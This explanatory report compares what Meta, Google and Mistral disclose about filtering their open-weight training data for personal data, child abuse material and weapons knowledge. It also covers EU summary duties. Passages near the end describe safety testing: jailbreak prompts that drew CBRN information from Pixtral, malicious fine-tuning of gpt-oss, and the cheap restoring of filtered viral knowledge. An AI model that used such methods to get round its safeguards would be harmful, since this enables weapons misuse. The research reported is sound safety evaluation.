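Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) acknowledges that large training collections can contain sensitive information "despite filtering efforts". To address this, Google limited how much each training sequence could influence the one-billion-parameter model, whether or not anyone had recognized the sequence as personal. A sequence is a block of 1,024 tokens, which may hold several short documents or part of a long one.

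The limit comes from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about a training method. Take a collection D and a copy D′ in which one sequence is blank. Training involves chance, so each collection could lead to many different models. Let M(D) be the model that results from D, and S any set of possible models. The method is differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

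and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. In words, blanking out one sequence barely changes the chance of any outcome. The smaller ε and δ are, the stronger the guarantee. VaultGemma's values are ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so one sequence can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e², or about 7.4, plus a very small amount.

A factor of 7.4 is large for some purposes. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular letter was in the training data could become up to 88% sure after studying the weights. But the same factor gives strong protection against extracting a secret. A blind guess at a random ten-digit phone number has a one in 10 billion chance of being right. If the number appeared in only one training sequence, access to VaultGemma could raise that chance to at most about 8.5 in 10 billion.

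Google achieved this by changing how VaultGemma learns. At each step, the training program calculates how each sequence in a batch would adjust the weights, shrinks any adjustment above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. The noise masks details found in only one sequence, but the model can still learn patterns that many sequences share. This works best with very large batches. VaultGemma's batches averaged about 518,000 sequences across 100,000 steps, and Google shortened the sequences to make batches of this size practical.

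The guarantee protects a sequence rather than a person. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. In the worst case, ε is multiplied by the number of copies, so seven copies raise the factor from 7.4 to about 1.2 million. The guarantee gives little protection to a home address that appears on hundreds of websites.

In Google's own test, with about a million samples, VaultGemma produced no memorized text, exact or approximate. Every other Gemma model tested had produced some. The cost was a much less capable model, as these benchmark scores show:

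| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Google compares VaultGemma's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier, such as GPT-2. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found VaultGemma less factual than Gemma 3 1B, with average factuality scores on science topics of 39.5% and 50.4% respectively. Some of these gaps may have causes other than differential privacy, since Gemma 3 was trained on newer data and learned partly from a larger model.

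A filter can remove every copy of a personal detail, but only if it recognizes the detail as personal data. Differential privacy needs no definition of personal data and covers details that a filter would miss, but its protection weakens when a detail recurs in the training data. Google used both for VaultGemma, training it with differential privacy on the same filtered data as Gemma 2. Differential privacy suits open weights because its guarantee holds whatever someone later does with the model. Outsiders still have to trust that Google carried out the training as described.

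### Training on users' data

A site blocklist is little help with data from a company's own service, which can also include things that people never meant to publish.

Meta used no user data for Llama 2 but included public Facebook and Instagram posts for Llama 4. The Muse Glimmer model card lists "information from Meta's products and services" without saying whether this means public posts, conversations with Meta's AI assistant or something else. The card names no safeguard for this information, and Meta's general page on training data says only that processing "may include" privacy safeguards.

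Google's Gemma 4 report lists web documents, code, images and audio as training data. It does not state whether any of this came from users of Google's products or describe safeguards specific to user data.

Mistral is more explicit in its *Data Processing Addendum*, part of its contract with business customers, which allows it to train its models on their personal data unless the "Customer opted-out of training" or uses a product that excludes training by default. The addendum does not distinguish between open-weight models and others. Mistral has a separate rule for voice messages, which by default are "not used to train our AI models", according to Mistral AI's *Are my voice messages private?*.

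Until July 2026, Mistral's privacy policy stated that the company did not train on inputs and outputs from the enterprise version of its chatbot, Le Chat, or from paid access to its API. An update that took effect on 27 July removed that sentence and extended the definition of user input to data from outside services that users connect to Mistral's products (ConductAtlas, 2026). ConductAtlas notes that the new policy does not state that Mistral now trains on the data it used to exclude. The addendum may still protect business customers, but only if they opt out or their product excludes training by default.

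## Child sexual abuse material

Meta, Google and Mistral have all promised to keep child sexual abuse material (CSAM) out of their training data, and each reports filtering for it. Google mentions the filter in its Gemma model cards. Meta names a detection tool it used on images for Llama 3, and Mistral tries to remove all nudity. None has published how much CSAM it found or how often its filters miss it.

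Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, defines CSAM in *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) as images or video of sexually explicit conduct involving a minor. It puts written material, such as grooming messages, under the broader term child sexual exploitation material (CSEM). A company that says only that it removes CSAM has therefore not disclosed whether it removes sexual writing about children.

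### How developers detect CSAM

The main method is hash matching. A program calculates a short code, or hash, from each image and looks it up in a database of hashes from known abuse images. Child protection organizations, including the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), compile these databases. A developer can use the hashes without possessing or viewing the images.

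A cryptographic hash changes completely if the file changes at all, so it misses a copy that someone has resized. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, depends on what the image looks like and can still match after small changes. Both kinds find only images that a child protection organization has already recorded.

For images that nobody has recorded, developers use classifiers. They can also block sites known to host CSAM.

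These methods suit images better than text. The same abuse image can circulate for years in near-identical copies, but a written passage is easy to reword, and the new version will not match the original's hash. For text, developers have to rely on classifiers, which must distinguish abusive writing from survivors' accounts, court judgments and advice for parents.

### The LAION-5B investigation

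Whether AI training data contained CSAM became a public question in December 2023, when *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported many hundreds of known instances in LAION-5B. David Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research institute. LAION-5B is a public dataset that the non-profit LAION built from Common Crawl, and it was partly used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. It lists the web addresses of about 5.8 billion images, with captions and some automatic scores, including the probability that each image is unsafe for work. The dataset doesn't include the images, which developers download themselves.

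Thiel described his method in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

1. He took the images that LAION's own classifier had scored as most likely to be unsafe and submitted their addresses to PhotoDNA.
2. He sent the matches to C3P, whose staff may lawfully view such images, to weed out errors.
3. He used the confirmed matches to search the dataset for images with similar content. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.
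4. He ran images that PhotoDNA did not recognize through a Thorn classifier designed to find new CSAM, and sent the highest-scoring ones to C3P.
5. He compared the cryptographic hashes in the dataset with NCMEC's database.

PhotoDNA accepted five requests a second by default, so checking the whole dataset would have taken about 37 years, and Thiel could check only a selection. About 30% of the addresses he checked no longer worked, so earlier models may have been trained on images he could not test. He guessed that the true total was two to five times what he had found. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* traces some of the material to mainstream social media and popular adult video sites, which a blocklist of abuse sites would not cover.

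LAION withdrew the dataset and checked it again with 16.2 million hashes from C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity. LAION (2024) reports these matches:

| Source of hashes | Hashes supplied | Links matched |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| Different links in total | | 2,236 |

The total includes the 1,008 links that the Stanford investigation had validated. It amounts to about one link in 2.6 million.

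C3P and the IWF together account for at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links, so nearly half matched only Thiel's much shorter list. This is probably because LAION compared cryptographic hashes, which miss altered copies, while Thiel built his list by searching the dataset with perceptual hashes and classifiers. LAION did not open any of the links, so some of Thiel's matches may have been false alarms.

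LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and argues that estimates of many thousands are therefore wrong. But the limit applies only to images whose exact hash was on one of the lists. Altered copies and unrecorded images could still be in the dataset.

Before the first release, LAION had applied what it called "rigorous filters", which relied on keywords and a classifier. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION could have removed every known image if it had worked with a child safety organization from the start. LAION later concluded that current filters alone were not reliable enough and recommended hash lists. Because real cases are so rare, a classifier's false alarms outnumber its correct detections. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless images, it would flag 5.8 million of them in a collection this size.

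Withdrawing the dataset did not affect the models already trained on it. Thiel estimated that people had made thousands of models from Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose weights were public.

### Why outsiders cannot repeat the check

Thiel told Hendrix that researchers may not lawfully search for CSAM and must report it if they come across it. Thiel avoided downloading any images by having PhotoDNA fetch them and C3P verify them. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, argue more generally that existing AI safety research relies on assumptions that do not fit the legal and ethical limits on child safety work.

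Thiel's workaround also depended on LAION publishing its list of image addresses. The developers of Llama, Mistral and Gemma models do not publish theirs, as LAION points out, so outsiders have nothing to submit to PhotoDNA. They also cannot extract the images from the weights, as researchers do with memorized text, because a model such as Gemma 4 takes images as input but outputs only text.

Even a fully open company could not publish a list of the CSAM it removed, because the list would direct people to the material. When LAION removed links to suspected CSAM from its dataset, it also removed tens of millions of other links, so that comparing the old and new versions does not reveal which ones led to the suspected material. LAION could still publish the number of matches, the sources of the hashes and the dates of the checks.

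### The Safety by Design commitments

In April 2024, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, an organization that promotes responsible technology, announced child safety principles for generative AI. Thorn (2024) names Google, Meta and Mistral AI among the companies that committed to them.

The full text, as published by Meta (2024), makes three commitments about training data:

- to avoid or mitigate data with a known risk of containing CSAM or CSEM
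- to detect and remove both from training data, and report confirmed CSAM to the authorities
- to address the risk created when a dataset contains both children and adult sexual content, since a model may combine the two

The last commitment covers only data for generating images, video and audio, so it is barely relevant to open-weight models that generate text. The other two have no such limit, and they extend to text because they include CSEM. Meta adds that it will apply the principles "as appropriate", which leaves it some discretion.

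Signatories also agreed to report their progress. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), compiled for Thorn, is the first annual report on all of them and covers April 2024 to April 2025. It includes Llama 4 but is too early to include Muse, Gemma 4 and Mistral Large 4. The companies supplied the information, and Thorn did not audit it. Thorn also assessed how much some companies still had to do, with their agreement. It published such assessments on training data for three smaller companies but not for Google, Meta or Mistral.

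### Google's statements

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, a model card, describes the CSAM filtering as "rigorous" and states that Google applied it "at multiple stages in the data preparation process". Earlier Gemma cards have the same sentence. It is a definite statement of what Google did, and is more prominent than anything comparable from Meta or Mistral. The card is voluntary, unlike the training-content summary that Google (2026) published for the same models under EU law.

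"Rigorous" is Google's own assessment, and LAION used the same word about filters that let more than 2,000 suspect links through. Google does not explain in the card what the stages were or whether the filter covered text as well as images. The equivalent sentence in Google's *ShieldGemma model card*, for a related model that checks images for harmful content, does not use the word "rigorous" or mention multiple stages. It is unclear whether Google filtered that data less thoroughly or just described the filtering more briefly.

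Google's *Progress update* (2025), its report on the Thorn principles, gives more detail. It repeats the wording about a rigorous process at multiple stages, with Gemma as the example, and names hash matching and child safety classifiers as methods. It does not specify whether the hashes were cryptographic or perceptual, a distinction that made a large difference in LAION-5B.

Google also writes that many of its training datasets come from sources with their own protections, such as Google Search, which removed more than a million web addresses from its index for CSAM in 2024. For training data, Google says only that in early 2025 it found and removed "a number of instances" and reported them to NCMEC. This is good evidence that Google had a working filter and that the protections at the source had missed some material. Google does not say whether any of the instances were in data meant for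 Gemma.

### Meta's statements

Meta's most specific statement is in the Llama 3 paper (Grattafiori et al.), which says that all the training images were scanned for CSAM with perceptual hashing tools such as PhotoDNA and with internal classifiers. Google's documents do not name a scanning product. Meta's statement applies to the experimental versions of Llama 3 that could interpret images, and the paper does not report how many images matched.

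For the Thorn report, Meta described a policy, covering every generation from Llama 1 to Llama 4, of filtering its data sources to help ensure that they contain no CSAM images or videos. Llama 1 and Llama 2 were trained on text, so this filtering had little to remove from their data. The policy does not address sexual writing about children.

According to Portnoff and Simpson, the policy also exempts datasets that people have fully reviewed and data from platforms that Meta believes already screen for CSAM using industry-standard methods. Meta judges platforms partly by whether their terms prohibit such material and whether they publicly state that they monitor for it. It may therefore skip its own filter because of another company's public assurances. This is a reason for caution, because the Stanford investigation found known CSAM from mainstream social media. Meta's own public Facebook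 and Instagram posts, which it used for Llama 4, also seem to qualify for the second exemption.

Meta has published less about its newer models, such as Muse Glimmer, whose card mentions no pretraining filter.

### Mistral's statements

Mistral told Thorn that it excludes sites associated with illegal content and runs its own classifiers on data before using it. For images, the classifiers remove all nudity without a further check of what each image shows. Mistral says it does this to limit its staff's exposure to disturbing material.

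LAION's results suggest that removing nudity would catch most known CSAM. The overwhelming majority of the matches in LAION-5B scored above 0.99 on the dataset's unsafe-for-work classifier, although Thiel also found 92 samples that scored below 0.95. Removing nudity also prevents a model from learning to combine adult sexual content with ordinary pictures of children. But it leaves less training data, and LAION removed 176 million entries, about 3% of the dataset, to make a version without most of its adult content.

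Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), an article on the first year of the commitments, warns that general adult-content filters can miss signals specific to CSAM, and recommends dedicated tools and expert review. Some child sexual exploitation material (CSEM) contains no nudity. Mistral's approach also makes reporting difficult, because a company that never distinguishes CSAM from other nudity has no confirmed cases to give the authorities.

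Mistral reported auditing 100% of its datasets for CSAM and CSEM. Portnoff and Simpson explain in a footnote that the figure refers to Mistral's filtering of adult content, so it shouldn't be read as a detection rate. Mistral chose not to disclose how well its classifiers perform. Outside tests of its Pixtral models, which process images, don't show this either, since they measure what the models generate rather than what was in the data.

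The signatories had also agreed to try to include a child safety section in their information about models. Mistral told Thorn that it was waiting for the final details of the EU AI Act before adding one to its model cards.

### Counts and error rates

The table compares the three companies' most detailed statements with those of Metaphysic, which makes visual effects for film studios.

| Company | Methods | CSAM found in training data | Accuracy |
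|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Hash matching, child safety classifiers | "A number of instances" | Not given |
| Meta (Llama 3 images) | PhotoDNA and similar tools, internal classifiers | Not given | Not given |
| Mistral | Removal of all nudity, blocked sites | Not given | Withheld |
| Metaphysic | Human review of every item, sexual-content classifiers | 0 | About 95% for sexual content |

Metaphysic's task was much easier because it trains only on footage that studios supply with the consent of the people shown. Its accuracy figure is for detecting sexual content in general, and it told Thorn that its tools for estimating age performed less well.

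Legal limits do not explain why the larger companies give no counts for training data. Google mentions "a number of instances" in training data, and in the same document reports more than 600 instances of apparent CSAM that people uploaded to its AI products in 2024. Anthropic gave Thorn an exact figure, 859, for uploads to its services. A company could have other reasons to withhold the number for training data. For example, readers might see a high count as a sign of careless collection when it might reflect a better filter.

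## Weapons knowledge: who claims to filter it

In the documents listed in the table below, Meta, Google and Mistral do not claim to have removed weapons knowledge from the pretraining data of any open-weight model. Meta and Google instead tested what their finished models knew, or what they could help people do. Meta did partly credit pretraining filters for Muse Spark's refusals on biological and chemical weapons, but the model was then closed, and Meta gave no details about the filters. OpenAI names a weapons filter in the model card for its open-weight gpt-oss models.

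Developers group weapons knowledge under the abbreviation CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. It needs its own filter because much of it comes from journals, textbooks, patents and laboratory manuals. A blocklist of harmful websites would not include a virology journal, and a count of obscene words would not flag its articles.

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a review from August 2026, treats pretraining data filtering and post-training as the two kinds of safeguard that developers can build into the model itself. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes strict filtering as one of the most promising safeguards for open weights, because undoing it often takes far more computing power than undoing post-training. AISI adds that developers have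 sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights.

### Filtering claims by release

| Model | Document | Filter aimed at weapons knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | Technical paper | Not mentioned |
| Llama 2 | Technical paper | Not mentioned |
| Llama 3 | Technical paper | General wording only ("unsafe content") |
| Llama 4 | Launch post | General wording only ("data filtering") |
| Muse Glimmer | Model card | Not mentioned |
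| Muse Spark Open | Launch post | Not mentioned |
| Gemma 1, 2 and 3 | Technical papers | General wording only ("unsafe utterances") |
| Gemma 4 | Technical report, paragraph on pretraining filters | General wording only (unsafe text) |
| Mistral 7B and Mixtral | Technical papers | Not mentioned |
| *For comparison:* Muse Spark (closed) | Launch post | Implied, without details |
| *For comparison:* OpenAI gpt-oss | Model card | Claimed |

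The filters that Meta and Google describe in general terms may have removed some weapons material. For Llama 3, Meta dropped sites ranked as harmful under its safety standards, which could have included a forum on making explosives. But a site-level filter would probably have kept the scientific literature, which contains the more advanced knowledge.

A company might filter weapons knowledge out of its pretraining data and choose not to mention it. If it published a list of the removed topics, a malicious user could use the list to find documents on them and train the model on those. This is a good reason to keep the list private, but a weaker reason not to disclose that a filter exists, since that alone reveals very little.

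### Meta's tests of Llama

For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues tested whether the models could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. They called the findings "marginal" and said they had mitigated them. For Llama 3, Meta ran an uplift study, which measures how much better people do a task with a model than without it.

Grattafiori and colleagues gave teams of two people six hours to write a plan for a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some teams had no formal training, while others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. The control teams could use only the internet. The rest also had Llama 3 with web search, code execution, and access to hundreds of relevant scientific papers.

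Specialists then scored the plans on four stages of an attack: acquiring an agent, producing it, turning it into a weapon and delivering it. They considered scientific accuracy, level of detail, the chance of avoiding detection and the likelihood of success. To reduce individual bias, Meta used a Delphi process, in which experts revise their scores after seeing how others judged the same work.

Teams with Llama 3 did not score significantly higher than teams with only the internet. Meta found the same result when it analysed the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models separately, and when it separated chemical from biological scenarios. It concluded that releasing the models had a low risk of making chemical or biological attacks more likely.

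The strength of this evidence depends on the size of the study. With 20 teams in each group, for example, a study would detect a moderate improvement of half a standard deviation only about one time in three. Grattafiori and colleagues report that they checked in advance that their sample was large enough, but they don't give the number of teams or the smallest improvement they could have detected.

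The study also reveals little about what Llama 3 learned in pretraining. The model had access to hundreds of papers during the exercise, so it might have given useful advice on a subject that a filter had removed from its training data. It might also have learned a great deal in pretraining without improving the plans, if the teams could find the same facts online or if their main difficulties were practical.

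In the Llama 4 model card, Meta describes "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" of whether the model could help malicious actors plan or carry out chemical and biological attacks, but gives no results. A year later, Meta published some scores for Llama 4 Maverick, the larger of the two released models, as a comparison in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*.

One of those scores is Maverick's 26.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in laboratory experiments. The test's developers found that expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions matched to each person's expertise. Maverick's score suggests that if Meta used a weapons filter for Llama 4, the filter left a lot of practical virology in the data. The score does not show that Maverick could help make a weapon, because solving such problems is useful in vaccine research as well as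 in weapons work.

### Google's tests of Gemma

Google tested its Gemma models' knowledge directly, which makes its results more relevant to filtering than an uplift study. The Gemma 1 model card lists CBRN risks among the dangerous capabilities Google tested for. The Gemma 2 paper describes an internal set of multiple-choice questions on biological, radiological and nuclear risks. For chemistry, Google used a method Macknight and colleagues developed to test knowledge of chemical hazards.

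Google's researchers concluded that Gemma 2's knowledge in these subjects was "low". They did not publish the scores, the number of questions or the level they would have considered high. The low knowledge could result from a weapons filter or from the model's size. Gemma 2 has at most 27 billion parameters, and smaller models retain fewer specialized facts.

Google repeated the tests for Gemma 3 and again described the model's knowledge as low. It reduced its other tests for extreme risks, reasoning that thorough testing of a more capable model often gives enough assurance about a weaker one. It kept the CBRN questions because Gemma 3 was better at science and mathematics than its predecessors.

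That principle works if the more capable model is safe because it lacks dangerous knowledge, but not if it is safe because the company screens requests on its own servers, which wouldn't protect a weaker model with public weights. Testing Gemma 3 directly on CBRN knowledge avoided this problem, but without scores outsiders can't compare the result with those for other models.

### Mistral's models

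Mistral reports no test of weapons knowledge in its papers on Mistral 7B and Mixtral. The refusal rate it published for Mistral Large 4 covers cybersecurity requests, not questions about CBRN weapons.

Enkrypt AI, a company that tests AI systems for safety problems, reported in May 2025 that two of Mistral's Pixtral models were 18 to 40 times more likely to produce dangerous CBRN information than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Enkrypt used prompts designed to bypass the models' safeguards. The result mainly reflects how readily the models answered, because GPT-4o and Claude may have had the same knowledge and refused to share it. The result is still some evidence that Mistral had not removed the subject from Pixtral's training data.

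### Meta's claim about Muse Spark

When Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, it reported that the model was strong at refusing dangerous requests, including those about biological and chemical weapons. It credited this to "pretraining data filtering", safety-focused post-training, and guardrails around the model. It did not describe the filter or disclose its error rate or how much text it removed. The wording suggests that Meta removed material on these weapons, but Meta did not say so explicitly.

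Crediting a filter with refusals is also unusual, because models learn to refuse mainly in post-training. A filter might help indirectly by removing documents that answer dangerous questions, so that post-training has less to override. Meta does not explain how filtering would lead to refusals.

Meta's safety report, dated 28 April, has a section on chemical and biological mitigations that lists refusals on sensitive topics, resistance to jailbreaks, measures to deter persistent misuse, and monitoring of users' behaviour. The section does not list a pretraining filter, but Meta writes that it has not outlined every measure, and it explains earlier in the report that full disclosure would weaken the protections. The section therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the claim in the launch post.

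Meta's refusal tests can't show how much the filter contributed. Meta AI, the company's assistant, refused 98.0% of the harmful requests in BioTIER, a set of 501 prompts about dangerous biology, and 99.4% of requests in Meta's own test on chemical weapons. The assistant runs Muse Spark behind additional guardrails, so these figures combine the effects of all three safeguards named in the launch post. Meta did not report results for a version trained without the filter.

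### Muse Spark's weapons knowledge before safeguards

Meta also tested a "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark, which had not gone through alignment training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to behave safely. Meta says this version had no safety interventions at the model level. If Meta filtered the pretraining data, that is strictly true only if it pretrained a second model on unfiltered data, which would have been extremely expensive. The helpful-only version much more likely had the same pretraining as the released one, and therefore the same filter.

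Meta used this version to assess the model's abilities "before safeguards". It worked with the British AI company Faculty and other specialists to write 44 tasks based on obstacles that would normally stop an attacker. The tasks covered making chemical agents, acquiring and producing biological ones, and planning and carrying out an attack. Experts wrote a scoring guide for each task. Meta rated an answer at least "possibly enabling" if it earned 50% of the available points and "likely enabling" if it earned 70%.

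The table shows how many tasks reached the lower threshold. The comparison model is the strongest of three open-weight models that Meta tested but did not name.

| Type of task | Muse Spark, helpful-only | Strongest open-weight comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Planning and operations | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

These scores are uncertain. Specialists disagreed about how to design and grade some of the tasks, and Meta used one of the open-weight models to grade all the answers. Meta also gave the models no tools or internet access, so it considers the results a lower limit on what the models could do.

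Based on these and other tests, Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" for chemical and biological threats before safeguards. Under the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, Meta's policy for severe risks, this rating means that releasing the model could contribute substantially to a catastrophic scenario. Meta lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" for the version in Meta AI after adding refusals, monitoring and other measures.

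If Meta had already filtered Muse Spark's pretraining data, the filter was not enough to keep the model out of the high-risk category. The filter may have covered only a few chemical or biological agents, or missed many relevant documents. It may also have worked as intended, and the model may have reconstructed some of the missing steps from ordinary chemistry and biology. Meta could distinguish between these explanations by training smaller models with and without the filter, but it does not describe such a comparison in the launch post or the section on mitigations.

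Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* covers a version of Muse Spark in which several copies of the model work on a problem in parallel. Meta again relied on the safeguards built for the original and judged them adequate. They include monitoring, which works only while Meta controls access to the model.

### The release of Muse Spark's weights

In the April assessment, Meta assumed that users would not have the weights, so it did not assess malicious fine-tuning, in which someone retrains a model to make it more dangerous. It promised further reports if it deployed the model in a substantially different way.

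In October, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a later version than the one it described in April. In the launch post, Meta writes that the model met the release thresholds in its framework, which it had by then renamed the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It also mentions the extra safety post-training, but does not mention a pretraining filter or say whether it filtered the data for version 1.2 in the same way as the original's.

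Meta's omission of the filter in October is surprising because, of the safeguards it described in April, the filter is the best suited to open weights. If the filter was still in place and worked well, Meta had more reason to mention it in October than in April. Meta may have thought the filter contributed little, or may have left it out because the announcement was short.

### Muse Glimmer's risk rating

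Muse Glimmer, the 30-billion-parameter model that Meta distilled from Muse Spark, came out two months earlier. In the model's card, which Unsloth reproduces, Meta rated its chemical and biological risk "moderate or lower". Meta based this rating on the model's scores on science tests and on the same kind of attack-related tasks it had used for Muse Spark, but the card omits the scores for those tasks.

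The table combines the card's science scores with those Meta published in April for Muse Spark and Llama 4 Maverick. Kimi K3 is a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

| Test | Llama 4 Maverick | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 41.2% | 41.5% | 50.6% | 58.9% | 54.4% |
| Virology (VCT) | 26.1% | 37.0% | 43.5% | 48.0% | 49.7% |
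| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 44.9% | 52.3% | 54.0% | 59.6% | 55.7% |
| Correcting laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 64.7% | 80.2% | 75.8% | 81.9% | 87.3% |

Meta argues that releasing Muse Glimmer is unlikely to enable new threats because it is about as capable as other models of its size and weaker than larger open-weight ones. This is a reasonable argument about the effect of one more release, since someone looking for help with a biological weapon would gain little from Muse Glimmer if they could already download Kimi K3.

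But the argument could hold even if Muse Glimmer has dangerous knowledge, because it depends on what other companies have released. As open-weight models improve, a developer can release increasingly capable models and still truthfully say that each adds little. Muse Glimmer scores higher than Llama 4 Maverick on all four tests, despite having less than a tenth as many parameters. The rating is therefore not evidence that Meta filtered weapons knowledge out of its training data.

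Google described Gemma 3's CBRN knowledge as low, but Gemma 4 31B outscores Muse Glimmer on three of the four tests. This does not contradict Google's finding, because Google tested an older model and these four tests cover general laboratory skills as well as knowledge of dangerous pathogens. But it is a reason not to assume that Gemma 4's CBRN knowledge is also low.

### Distillation and the teacher's filter

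Meta trained Muse Glimmer on Muse Spark's outputs. Whether Muse Glimmer benefits from any filter used for Muse Spark depends on how Meta carried out the distillation and what else it trained the smaller model on.

In one form of distillation, a larger model (the teacher) answers a set of prompts, and a smaller one (the student) learns to imitate the answers. If a filter had kept a procedure out of the teacher's training data, and the teacher could not derive it, the teacher's answers would not contain it. A student trained only on those answers would also lack the procedure.

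In another form of distillation, both models process the same text, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Developers can combine this with ordinary training, in which the student also learns to predict the actual text. If a virology manual was filtered out of the teacher's data but remains in the student's, the student can then learn from it directly.

Muse Glimmer had its own training data, in more than 100 languages. A weapons filter on Muse Spark's data would therefore reliably protect Muse Glimmer only if Meta had also applied it to this data, including the parts that are not in English. Meta does not make clear in its card whether it did, and NVIDIA does not name the datasets in its card for the model.

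The student can also learn dangerous knowledge that the teacher's filter missed. On WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, the two models' biology scores differ by less than two percentage points.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI makes a much clearer claim in its card for gpt-oss, two open-weight models from August 2025. It says it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o. It does not say how much text the filters removed or give their error rates, so readers still cannot judge how thorough the filtering was.

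In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI also tested what a malicious user might achieve by retraining gpt-oss. Its researchers trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. The retrained model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level for biological risk. Meta left this kind of test out of its April assessment of Muse Spark. However, OpenAI's test measures the combined result of everything the model learned, so it does not show how much of the gap with o3 was due to the filter.

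A filter's protection also depends on how easily someone can replace what it removed. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, using ESM-2, a family of models that learn patterns in protein sequences instead of sentences. They removed viral proteins from the pretraining data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins, especially those from viruses that infect humans, but kept most of their ability on other proteins.

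The researchers then trained the filtered models on sequences from the missing virus families, which restored the lost performance. This cost only about $80 in computing time, even for the largest model. The result may not apply to gpt-oss, because a protein model's missing material is a set of sequences in a standard format, which are probably easier to find and check than text about weapons. Maiwald and colleagues also found that recovery cost more for larger models, and the largest they tested was a tenth the size of Muse Glimmer.

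## Training-data summaries required by law

Most of the statements discussed so far come from documents the companies chose to publish. Since August 2025, the EU has also required a public summary of the data used to train each general-purpose model, including how the provider removes illegal content. Google writes in its summary for Gemma 4 that its filtering "may involve" removing pornography, violence and CSAM. Mistral describes filters and safety classifiers without naming any kind of content they target, and Meta refers to "proactive measures". Companies do not have to report in the summary how much they removed, how often their filters fail, or whether they filtered hazardous knowledge that is legal to publish.

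### What the template asks for

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" training-data summary that follows a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission published the template on 24 July 2025 and calls it a "common minimal baseline", so companies may disclose more.

The template has three parts, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains in *Just in time*. The first covers the model, its provider and the rough size of the training data. The second lists the main datasets and summarises the websites that supplied the most crawled content. The third covers data processing, and its section 3.2, "Removal of illegal content", has a single box for a "general description of measures taken".

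A company can fill in the box on illegal content without saying what content it looked for, which tools it used or how much it removed. It could put those details in Section 3.3, an optional box for anything else about data processing. Google left Section 3.3 blank for Gemma 4, while Mistral marked it as not applicable for Ministral 3, as did Meta for Muse Spark.

Section 3.2 of the template covers only illegal content, which includes CSAM but not most pornography or much of the toxic text that Meta left in the data for Llama 2. Instructions for making a weapon can count as terrorist content under EU law if someone publishes them to help with an attack, but virology papers and chemistry textbooks are legal. A company would have no reason to mention a filter for weapons knowledge here, so a summary that omits one is not evidence that the company has none. The template also has no question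 about removing personal data.

### Deadlines and publication dates

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Providers must publish a summary for each newly released model |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office can enforce the duty |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |

The last deadline applies to Llama 4 and Gemma 3, both released in spring 2025, and to earlier models. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes a limited exception for providers that, despite their best efforts, cannot supply some of the information about these models.

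For newer models, providers must publish the summary no later than the day the model goes on the EU market, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It must appear on their own website and wherever they distribute the model. For an open-weight model, that includes the platforms where people download the weights.

The companies missed this deadline for several models. In December 2025, the digital policy think tank Open Future criticized Mistral in an opinion piece, *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, for releasing its Mistral 3 models without a meaningful summary. In March 2026, Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that Google was among the leading developers that still had not published a summary.

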